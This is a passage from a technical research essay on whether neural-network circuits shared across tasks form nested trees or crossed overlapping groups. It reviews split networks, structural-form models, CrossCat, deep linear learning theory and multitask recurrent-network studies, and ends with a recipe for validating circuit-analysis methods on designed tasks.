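A crossed structure can also give different trees under different measures, as the faces show. In a second experiment, people learned a name for each face, and the researchers counted how often they confused one face with another. The main branches of the tree from these confusions were expressions, whereas in the tree from the similarity ratings they were shapes. If an overlap tree and a faithfulness tree have different main branches, a crossed structure could also be the cause.

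Corter and Tversky use Freedman and Lane's method to test whether marked segments improve on a tree by more than chance. They shuffle the additive tree's errors among the pairs of items and add them to the distances the tree predicts. Each shuffle gives a data set with the same tree and the same amount of error, but without any consistent overlap. In six of their seven data sets, the real improvement was larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. The exception was a set of seven Romance languages, where three marked segments raised the explained variance from 88% to 94%, which was not significant. A researcher who uses this test on circuits should let the program choose new segments for every shuffle, because reusing segments chosen to fit the real data would bias the comparison in favor of those data.

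Extended trees suit the hypothesis that sharing is mostly a tree with a few exceptions, because the program first fits a tree and then looks for groups that cut across it. But a good fit doesn't identify a unique set of groups. Corter and Tversky report a proof that extended trees and additive clustering can always fit the same data equally well with the same number of parameters, though often with different groups. The component-by-task table can help show which groups correspond to actual components.

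### Split networks

Biologists often draw the conflicting groupings, for example in a split network. Bryant and Moulton explain in *Neighbor-Net* (2004) that such a network can show splits (divisions of the items into two sides) that no single tree could contain. Each split appears as a set of parallel lines, and two conflicting splits form a box. The distance between two items is the length of the shortest path between them.

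The crossed example gives a rectangle with a task at each corner. If we measure the distance between two tasks by the number of components that only one of them uses, tasks with the same operation are 6 apart, tasks with the same format are 8 apart and tasks that share neither are 14 apart. The sides of the rectangle are therefore 8 and 6, the numbers of operation and format components. The path from adding in digits to copying in words goes along both sides. For any four items, the delta score is the shorter side of their rectangle divided by the longer one. The drawing can't show that four of the eight operation components are for adding and four for copying, because a split only records which tasks are on different sides.

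Hans-Jürgen Bandelt and Andreas Dress introduced split decomposition, the older of two common methods, in 1992. It tests each split on every group of four items with two on each side, and removes the split if any group contradicts it. With many items, it may therefore keep few splits. For 110 DNA sequences from *Salmonella* bacteria, split decomposition gave a tree, while Bryant and Moulton's method, NeighborNet, gave a network with many boxes.

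NeighborNet works much like hierarchical clustering, except that it delays merging. It merges paired items only after one of them has been paired a second time, and then replaces the three linked items with two. An item can therefore have a neighbour on each side, as a task would if it shared some components with one family and some with another. This process orders the items around a circle, and a split is allowed only if one straight cut through the circle can make it. NeighborNet then finds the non-negative split lengths that best match the distances. In 2004, this took a few minutes for more than 300 items on an ordinary laptop.

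If the distances fit a tree exactly, NeighborNet returns that tree, and otherwise it can show the conflict. But the circle limits what it can draw. Suppose the invented network does each of its four tasks in both English and French, making eight tasks. Three straight cuts divide the edge of a circle into at most six arcs, so they can't separate eight tasks by operation, format and language. NeighborNet has to leave out or distort part of the sharing. Bryant and Moulton found this problem with 12 gene sequences whose true groupings did not all fit in a flat drawing.

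Boxes can also come from noise. Bryant and Moulton's network for 135 human mitochondrial sequences has boxes throughout, which they attribute to sampling error because the data had many sequences and few informative positions in each. They recommend using a network to explore data, much like a scatter plot, and then checking each conflict in other ways. For example, when they removed one stretch of DNA from seven of the *Salmonella* sequences, almost all the boxes disappeared. The equivalent for a language model would be to remove the components of one layer at a time and see which boxes disappear.

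The published scores for Qwen3-8B show why the check is necessary. The distances calculated earlier give a box with sides of 0.26 and 0.15 for arithmetic in digits, spelling out a formula, arithmetic parsing and sentence parsing. The stronger split separates the two arithmetic tasks from the other two, and the weaker one separates the two parsing tasks from the rest. However, the box may not be evidence that the model has components for arithmetic and, cutting across them, components for parsing. Any four items fit a box exactly if their distances obey the triangle inequality, because the box has six lengths to match six distances. Random rearrangements of these distances also often give a conflict this large.

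### Trees and maps

A tree can also fail because the tasks differ by degree and do not form groups. Additions with two, three and four digits, for example, might lie along a line. In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982) studied how to distinguish such data from tree-structured data. They generated artificial distances from points on a plane and from additive trees, added various amounts of noise, and fitted both models to each data set. The correct model fitted better at every noise level. The two models also fitted their own kinds of data about equally well, so neither had a built-in advantage. When they applied both models to about twenty real data sets, one model or the other fitted clearly better in most cases.

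They found two properties of the distances that help to tell the models apart:

- **Skewness.** In a tree whose first split separates eight tasks into two groups of four, 16 of the 28 pairs are on opposite sides and far apart. Most distances are therefore large, with a tail of small ones, which makes the skewness negative.
- **Elongated triangles.** The share of triangles with a short base and two equal long sides shows how close the distances are to an ultrametric, as in Murtagh's test.

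Both diagnostics work on the invented networks. The nested network with distances of 0.50 and 0.75 has a skewness of −0.71 and only elongated triangles, while the crossed example has a skewness of 0.43 and no elongated triangles. With only six distances per network, these figures would be very sensitive to noise in real data. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) provides a more recent index of how well judgments fit an ultrametric, and a test for asymmetry, which cross-task faithfulness would often fail.

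Comparing a tree with a spatial model can miss an overlapping structure. For Corter and Tversky's faces, a two-dimensional spatial model explained 56% of the variance and an additive tree 58%, so neither fit well. The spatial model needed four dimensions to explain 99%, and it then had more than twice as many parameters as the extended tree. When a tree and a two-dimensional model both fit poorly, overlapping groups are a natural next step.

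### Comparing structural forms

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, compare a wider range of possibilities, including trees, chains, rings, grids and separate groups. Given data D, their method looks for the form F and the particular structure S with the highest probability:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) P(S | F) P(F)

P(D | S) is high when items close together in the structure have similar features. P(S | F) is the probability of the structure given its form, and P(F) is the prior probability of the form. The method found a tree for animals, a chain for the votes of Supreme Court judges and separate groups for friendships among prisoners. For a neural network, the items would be tasks, and each component would be a feature that a task has or lacks.

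The middle term penalizes flexibility. Lake and Gureckis's lecture slides, *Probabilistic graphical models*, reproduce a passage of the paper that explains this with chains and grids. Every chain is also a grid, one item wide, so a grid can fit any data that a chain can. But there are many more possible grids, so each gets a smaller share of the probability, and a chain scores higher if it is enough to fit the data. A tree of tasks would have the same advantage over any more flexible form that fitted the data no better.

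Four tasks are too few for this comparison. A two-by-two grid has the same connections as a ring of four items, so we could not tell from the crossed example which form is right. A grid also puts its rows and columns in order, which suits numbers of increasing length but not a choice between English, French and Arabic.

Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) object in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* that the method considers only the forms the researcher supplies. If the true structure is a tree with a few cross-links and the list has only trees and grids, the method will choose a wrong form, however high the probability it assigns to that form. Their own model searches for a graph with few connections, without a list of forms.

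CrossCat, which Patrick Shafto, Charles Kemp, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum developed, looks for several groupings of the same items. It sorts the features into sets called views, and within each view it sorts the items into categories. Both steps are probabilistic, and the program infers the number of views and categories from the data. It repeatedly reassigns features and items at random, favouring arrangements that explain the data well, so a large table can take a long time to fit.

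The crossed example should give two views once there are enough components:

| View | Components | Grouping of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 8 | The two adding tasks; the two copying tasks |
| Format | 6 | The two digit tasks; the two word tasks |

The backbone components could go in either view, since every task uses them. Finding more than one view doesn't prove that the groupings cross, because CrossCat can also put two levels of a tree in separate views. The researcher has to check whether a category in one view partly overlaps a category in another. Treating edges from the same attention head as independent will make results from CrossCat, Kemp and Tenenbaum's method, and the bootstrap look much more certain than they are.

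### Predicting what the model has not seen

An overlapping model that includes the best tree as a special case fits the same data at least as well as that tree. For ten tasks, an additive tree has at most 17 branch lengths, while a NeighborNet network can have 45 splits, one for each pairwise distance. A concept lattice describes any component-by-task table without error. A better fit therefore supports overlap only if the model also predicts data that wasn't used to fit it.

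One way to compare a tree with an overlapping model is to hold out components. The researcher fits both models to most of the table, then hides one entry of each remaining component and uses each model to predict it from the visible entries. In the crossed example, suppose the hidden entry is whether copying in digits uses a digits component. The visible entries show that adding in digits uses it and the two word tasks don't. A tree by operation allows no group that contains just the two digit tasks, so it wrongly predicts that copying in digits doesn't use the component. An overlapping model that has learned the digits group from other components correctly predicts that it does.

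The same test can count against overlap. Suppose the sharing is nested, but mistakes in the table make two components appear to serve both digit tasks. A flexible model may add a digits group to account for them. It will then predict more such components among those held out, and if they don't appear, the tree's predictions will be more accurate.

Holding out a whole task is a harder test. Suppose we know the circuits for adding in digits, adding in words and copying in digits, and want to predict the circuit for copying in words. If operation and format are independent, it should contain:

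- the components that all three known tasks use (2 backbone components)
- those that copying in digits uses and adding in digits doesn't (4 for copying)
- those that adding in words uses and adding in digits doesn't (3 for words).

These are exactly the nine components in the circuit. A tree that puts copying in words next to copying in digits would, at best, predict the nine components used for copying in digits. Six of them are correct, but the three digits components are wrong and the three words components are missing. A researcher could run this test on a real model with any two independent choices, such as the operation and the language of the prompt, and would need only four circuits. Neither prediction would include components used only for copying in words, so the overlapping prediction might not match the circuit exactly even in a perfectly crossed network.

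Holding out whole attention heads or layers is safer than holding out single edges, because edges from the same head are not independent. Similarly, when tasks are held out, two versions of the same prompt template should either both be held out or both be used for fitting.

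## What happens in networks whose task structure is known in advance?

When a tree model and an overlapping model give different descriptions of a language model's circuits, researchers have no known pattern of sharing to check them against. They can come closer to having one by designing the tasks themselves and training a small network on them. They can then test whether nested tasks lead to nested sharing, and whether the usual analysis can distinguish nested sharing from crossed sharing.

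### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network has to give the item's properties, such as being able to fly. What it learns depends on a table of correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition splits this table into separate patterns, called modes:

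table = Σₖ sₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each vₖ places the items along one distinction, such as from animals to plants. The matching uₖ places the properties along the same distinction, with moving at the animal end and having roots at the plant end. The singular value sₖ measures how much of the table the distinction accounts for.

If the network starts with very small weights, it learns each mode separately, along an S-shaped curve. The time this takes is

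t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the speed of learning and ε is the mode's tiny starting strength. A distinction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. A network with only one layer of weights learns all the modes at about the same time, so the order comes from depth.

Saxe and colleagues then generated properties that pass down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of changing on each branch. In such data, the broad distinctions have the largest singular values, so the network separates animals from plants first, and birds from fish later. An earlier nonlinear network, trained on similar data, learned in the same order. But in some hierarchies, the similarity between certain subgroups is negative. The finer categories can then have larger singular values, in which case the network learns them first.

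### The same order from crossed data

Kaarel's proposal of a task tree cites work by Saxe and colleagues as one motivation, but in their theory the tree comes from the data. Saxe and colleagues also worked out what the network learns from clusters, rings, grids and orderings, and in each case its representations take on the structure of the data. For a ring, the modes are waves around the ring. They also include a distinction that cuts across the tree, between male and female, which links animals and plants from distant branches. The network learns a mode for it that spans those branches.

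Learning broad distinctions before fine ones doesn't show that the data are nested. We can see this by treating the tables of the two invented networks as data, with the four tasks as items and the components as properties. The singular values, apart from a common scale, are:

| Distinction | Crossed table | Nested table |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 4.69 | 6.08 |
| Adding against copying | 2.83 | 3.61 |
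| Digits against words | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Adding in digits and copying in words against the other two | 0 | 2.24 |

With either table, the network would first separate adding from copying and then separate the two items in each pair, so training would look like a growing tree both times. The difference is in the last row, where the value is 0 in the crossed case. The hidden representations of the four items therefore end up at the corners of a rectangle, and the step from digits to words is the same for adding as for copying. In the nested case, the four points do not lie in one plane.

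### From representations to shared parts

The theory describes items within one task, so it only partly applies to circuits that several tasks share. A network that performs many tasks must change how it processes an input depending on the instruction. Saxe and colleagues list this kind of context-dependent computation as one thing that requires a nonlinear network.

The theory also doesn't determine what individual neurons do. It fixes how similar the hidden representations of any two items are, but any rotation of the hidden layer works equally well. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights, the similarities were nearly identical, but the neurons behaved differently and each responded to a mixture of items. So the similarities could fit a tree perfectly while a component-by-task table with neurons as its components showed no nesting. With large starting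 weights, even the similarities differed between networks.

This result supports a tree of representations only in networks that start from small weights and are trained on hierarchical data. Evidence about shared parts has to come from networks that perform several tasks.

### Tasks that share nothing by design

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed a family of tasks called multitask sparse parity in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. The input is a string of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the task. Each task has its own small set of task bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The main experiments used 500 tasks and 100 task bits, with 3 bits per task, and some tasks were much more frequent than others. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. *An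 exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) connects this behaviour to the learning curves that Saxe and colleagues derived.

The intended structure is a tree with a single level, in which every task has its own computation, but the tasks share input bits. Each task uses a random set of bits. A bit belongs to 15 tasks on average, and about a quarter of all pairs of bits occur together in at least one task. Such a pair almost always crosses, because each bit also occurs in tasks without the other. A researcher who counted connections from the input could therefore find many crossings even in a network that computes every answer separately.

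*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* proposes changing these tasks so that they are related in chosen ways. The last column below shows what we would expect the tasks to share if a network computed each intended piece of computation once and reused it.

| Proposed tasks | Similarity of two tasks | Expected sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps, each with the same two options for every task | Number of steps that match | Crossed |
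| Several steps, where the options depend on earlier choices | Number of steps before the tasks diverge | Nested |
| Two parities joined by a logical AND | Whether they have a parity in common | Usually crossed |
| The parity of a chosen set of bits | Number of bits in common | Usually crossed |

Only the second design is a tree of any depth. If the first design has two steps, it is the crossed example without its backbone, since one step could be the operation and the other the format. The post also suggests making all tasks equally frequent. It claims only that a network would plausibly learn these structures, and two later studies show why that caution is justified.

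### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, let several control bits be 1 at once, which combines the corresponding simple tasks into a composite task. The answer is the parity of all those tasks' bits, and no two simple tasks share a bit. In one experiment, each of four simple tasks used 4 of the 64 task bits, so the composite task required the parity of 16 bits.

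When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 learned it from data that contained only the composite task. One explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to find a parity of 16 bits directly. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded, which supports this explanation.

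If that explanation is right, the sharing is crossed, as it would be for the combined string operations. The neurons for each simple parity serve both that parity's own task and the composite task, so all six pairs of simple parities cross.

Michaud and colleagues call a composite task and its simple tasks a skill tree. The name fits a diagram of prerequisites, with the composite task at the top and the skills it needs below. But the diagram is a tree only if no two otherwise unrelated tasks use the same skill. For example, reading digits is a prerequisite for both adding and copying numbers written in digits, so it would have to appear under both.

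Prerequisites can also form a tree when shared computation does not. If every task builds directly on at most one other task, each component serves one task and everything built on it, so sharing is nested. But a composite task builds on several tasks and uses components from each, so the sets of tasks that use those components can overlap without one containing the other.

The same study shows that tasks with no skills in common can still share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate skill trees, each with three simple tasks and one composite task. They then removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first composite task, and briefly retrained the network on that task. After removing as many neurons as they could without losing the first composite task, they could often still recover some performance on the second. How entangled the two tasks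 were depended heavily on the network's random starting point, and in some networks the removal eliminated the second task. An analysis of neurons could therefore find sharing between two skill trees that were designed to have nothing in common.

### One set of tasks, two ways to learn it

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, built tasks that should give nested sharing. Each task combines the answer of the task above it with a parity of its own using NAND, which returns 0 only if both inputs are 1. NAND is useful because the order of the steps matters. A long parity comes out the same however its bits are grouped, so it has no unique intermediate steps for a method to recover.

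They then changed only how often the two levels of tasks appeared in training. When the lower tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the upper ones, the networks learned the upper tasks first, which is compatible with reusing them. When the lower tasks appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of the lower tasks first, which suggests a direct route that bypasses the upper task. Because the correct answers were the same in both cases, the results suggest that a tree of tasks does not guarantee a tree inside the network. However, the order of learning is only indirect evidence of what the networks reused, and the experiment used three random seeds.

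Learning curves can also show separate pieces of a computation. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private parity with one that all 32 shared. The error on one task fell to about half a bit when the network learned the private parity, then to almost zero when it learned the shared one. We would expect half a bit after the first step because the answer is always 1 when the private parity is 0 and depends on the shared parity otherwise. If many tasks improved together at the second step, that would be evidence of sharing, and the evidence wouldn't depend on any circuit-finding method.

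### Recurrent networks with many cognitive tasks

Researchers in neuroscience have studied a richer set of tasks, modelled on laboratory experiments with animals. They use recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another and whose activity unfolds over time. In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle and has to respond in the same direction ("pro") or the opposite one ("anti"), sometimes after a delay.

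In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one network on 20 such tasks. Units formed clusters according to the tasks in which their activity varied most. According to *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024), setting one cluster's output to zero harmed the tasks that needed a particular computation and left others unaffected. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) had applied a similar analysis to a network that answers questions about images.

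Yang and colleagues also got a network to perform some tasks without training by adding and subtracting the inputs that identify other tasks. For example, the input for remembering a direction and responding opposite to it might be "remember and respond pro" plus "respond anti" minus "respond pro". This arithmetic derives the input for one combination of memory and response rule from the inputs for the other three, so it suits a crossed structure. Driscoll and colleagues say it is still an open question why this works.

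Their own study used 15 tasks and divided each one into periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. They looked for dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity that carry out one computation. For example, several tasks that require memory of a direction use the same ring attractor, a ring of stable states with one position for each direction. To check whether two tasks share a motif, the researchers gradually changed the instruction from one task to the other. They counted the motif as shared if the stable states moved smoothly, without suddenly appearing or vanishing. A sudden change along one path between the instructions doesn't prove that the motifs differ, because another path might be smooth.

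The motifs suggest this pattern for four of the tasks:

| Motif | DelayPro | DelayAnti | MemoryPro | MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro stimulus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti stimulus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory of a direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tasks can combine the memory motif with either stimulus motif. MemoryAnti shares the anti-stimulus motif with DelayAnti and the memory motif with MemoryPro. Disabling the cluster for anti stimuli barely changed the activity in MemoryPro, which suggests that MemoryPro does not rely on the anti-stimulus motif. The evidence that DelayAnti does not need the memory motif is weaker, because this is only assumed from the fact that its response signal directly follows the stimulus.

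A training experiment supports the crossed reading. The researchers trained five networks on each of several sets of tasks, froze the connections between the units, and then let the networks learn MemoryAnti by adjusting only the weights for its instruction. Networks that already knew DelayAnti and MemoryPro learned it about as quickly and as well as networks that knew all 14 other tasks. Those that knew DelayPro and MemoryPro, and so lacked the anti motif, learned slowly and unreliably. The fast learning from DelayAnti and MemoryPro is hard to explain with a tree that puts MemoryAnti in a single family, because MemoryAnti shares computation with a different task in each period.

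Some of the sharing fits a tree, since two tasks that sort directions into categories use the same motifs for receiving and remembering the stimulus. Three other tasks had at least one period unlike anything else in the set. Driscoll and colleagues describe the tasks as hierarchically organised by similarity, but they sorted both the units and the task periods by hierarchical clustering, which always produces a hierarchy. They also acknowledge that their choice of where to cut the dendrogram into clusters was arbitrary.

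The clustering also treats each period as a separate item, which can hide overlap between groups of tasks. The stimulus period of MemoryAnti can go next to that of DelayAnti, and its memory period next to that of MemoryPro. A tree of periods can then fit well, even though a tree of whole tasks could put MemoryAnti in only one place. Language-model tasks may have the same problem if reading the question, finding the information and writing the answer each share computation with different tasks.

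Much larger networks without noise still reused motifs, so sharing did not seem to result from a shortage of units. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) found that monkeys switching between three related tasks also reused the same patterns of brain activity.

### Clusters that depend on the kind of unit

Whether these clusters are visible depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) repeats the experiment with 11 tasks and 256 units, and compares two functions. Softplus gives only positive outputs, while tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1. The measure, which comes from Yang and colleagues, is

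fractional variance = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where V_A and V_B are how much a unit's activity varies in tasks A and B. A unit counts as specialised if the result is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its activity varies more than three times as much in one task as in the other. For one pair of dissimilar tasks, 74% of the units were specialised with softplus and only 30% with tanh. Both networks had learned all 11 tasks to more than 95% accuracy.

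Driscoll and colleagues found the same contrast across 48 combinations of network settings, but the similarities between task periods were much alike whichever activation function they used. They conclude that the tanh networks also have the clusters, but spread each one across many units. The theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts this problem, since a rotation can hide a structure from anyone who looks at single units. A component-by-task table could therefore show clear groups for one network and a large shared backbone for another, although both use the same motifs.

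More recent work helps only partly with finding motifs automatically. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) offers a faster diagnostic for a network with 15 tasks, but reports that showing reuse would still require a detailed analysis of each task. Other researchers build reuse into the network. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) gives a network separate modules and uses a second network to choose between them. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025) describe a family of tasks using a common vocabulary of periods and reuse parts of the network as new tasks arrive. Such networks can't show whether ordinary training produces sharing, but they are useful for testing methods of detecting it, because their builders can record which modules each task uses.

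### A validation recipe

A method that claims to find a tree should first be able to tell networks with nested tasks from networks with crossed tasks. These experiments suggest how to test it:

1. **Design three sets of eight tasks.** In the crossed set, each task has three steps with two options per step, and the options are the same for every task. In the nested set, the options at each step depend on the earlier choices. In the third set, the tasks have nothing in common. Keep the length of the input, the difficulty and the frequency of the tasks as similar as possible.
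2. **Train about 20 networks on each set.** Use different random starting points and at least two activation functions.
3. **Check what the networks learned.** Disable the parts that seem to perform one step and see which tasks fail. If a network has found a shortcut, its true structure isn't the intended one, and it can't serve as a test of the method.
4. **Run the same analysis on every network.** Find the circuits, measure the overlaps, draw the tree and calculate the scores, without using the labels.
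5. **Classify networks the method has not seen.** Choose the cut-offs with half of the networks and test them on the rest. Between the nested and crossed sets, that leaves 20 networks, and guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

The third set is necessary because some scores are similar for a crossed network and for one with no structure. If we measure distance by the number of steps on which two tasks differ, the average delta score is 0 for the nested set and 0.47 for the crossed set. Tasks that share nothing have nearly equal distances, and small random errors in equal distances give an average of 0.5, so a researcher who looked only at the average delta score could mistake noise for crossings. The Q-residual would separate the two cases, because it averages 0.70 for the crossed set and about 0.006 for equal distances with errors of 5%.

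In Step 3, the share of networks that learned the intended steps also shows how often training on nested tasks produces nested sharing and how often training on crossed tasks produces crossed sharing. If very few did, researchers could still test the method on networks with built-in modules.

Real networks are unlikely to be pure trees or pure lattices, so the last part of the test mixes the two designs. A researcher can start from the nested set and make one step common to two tasks in different branches, then to four, and so on. The amount of overlap needed before the method first detects it shows how much the method could miss in a language model, where the circuits are noisier and the true structure is unknown.
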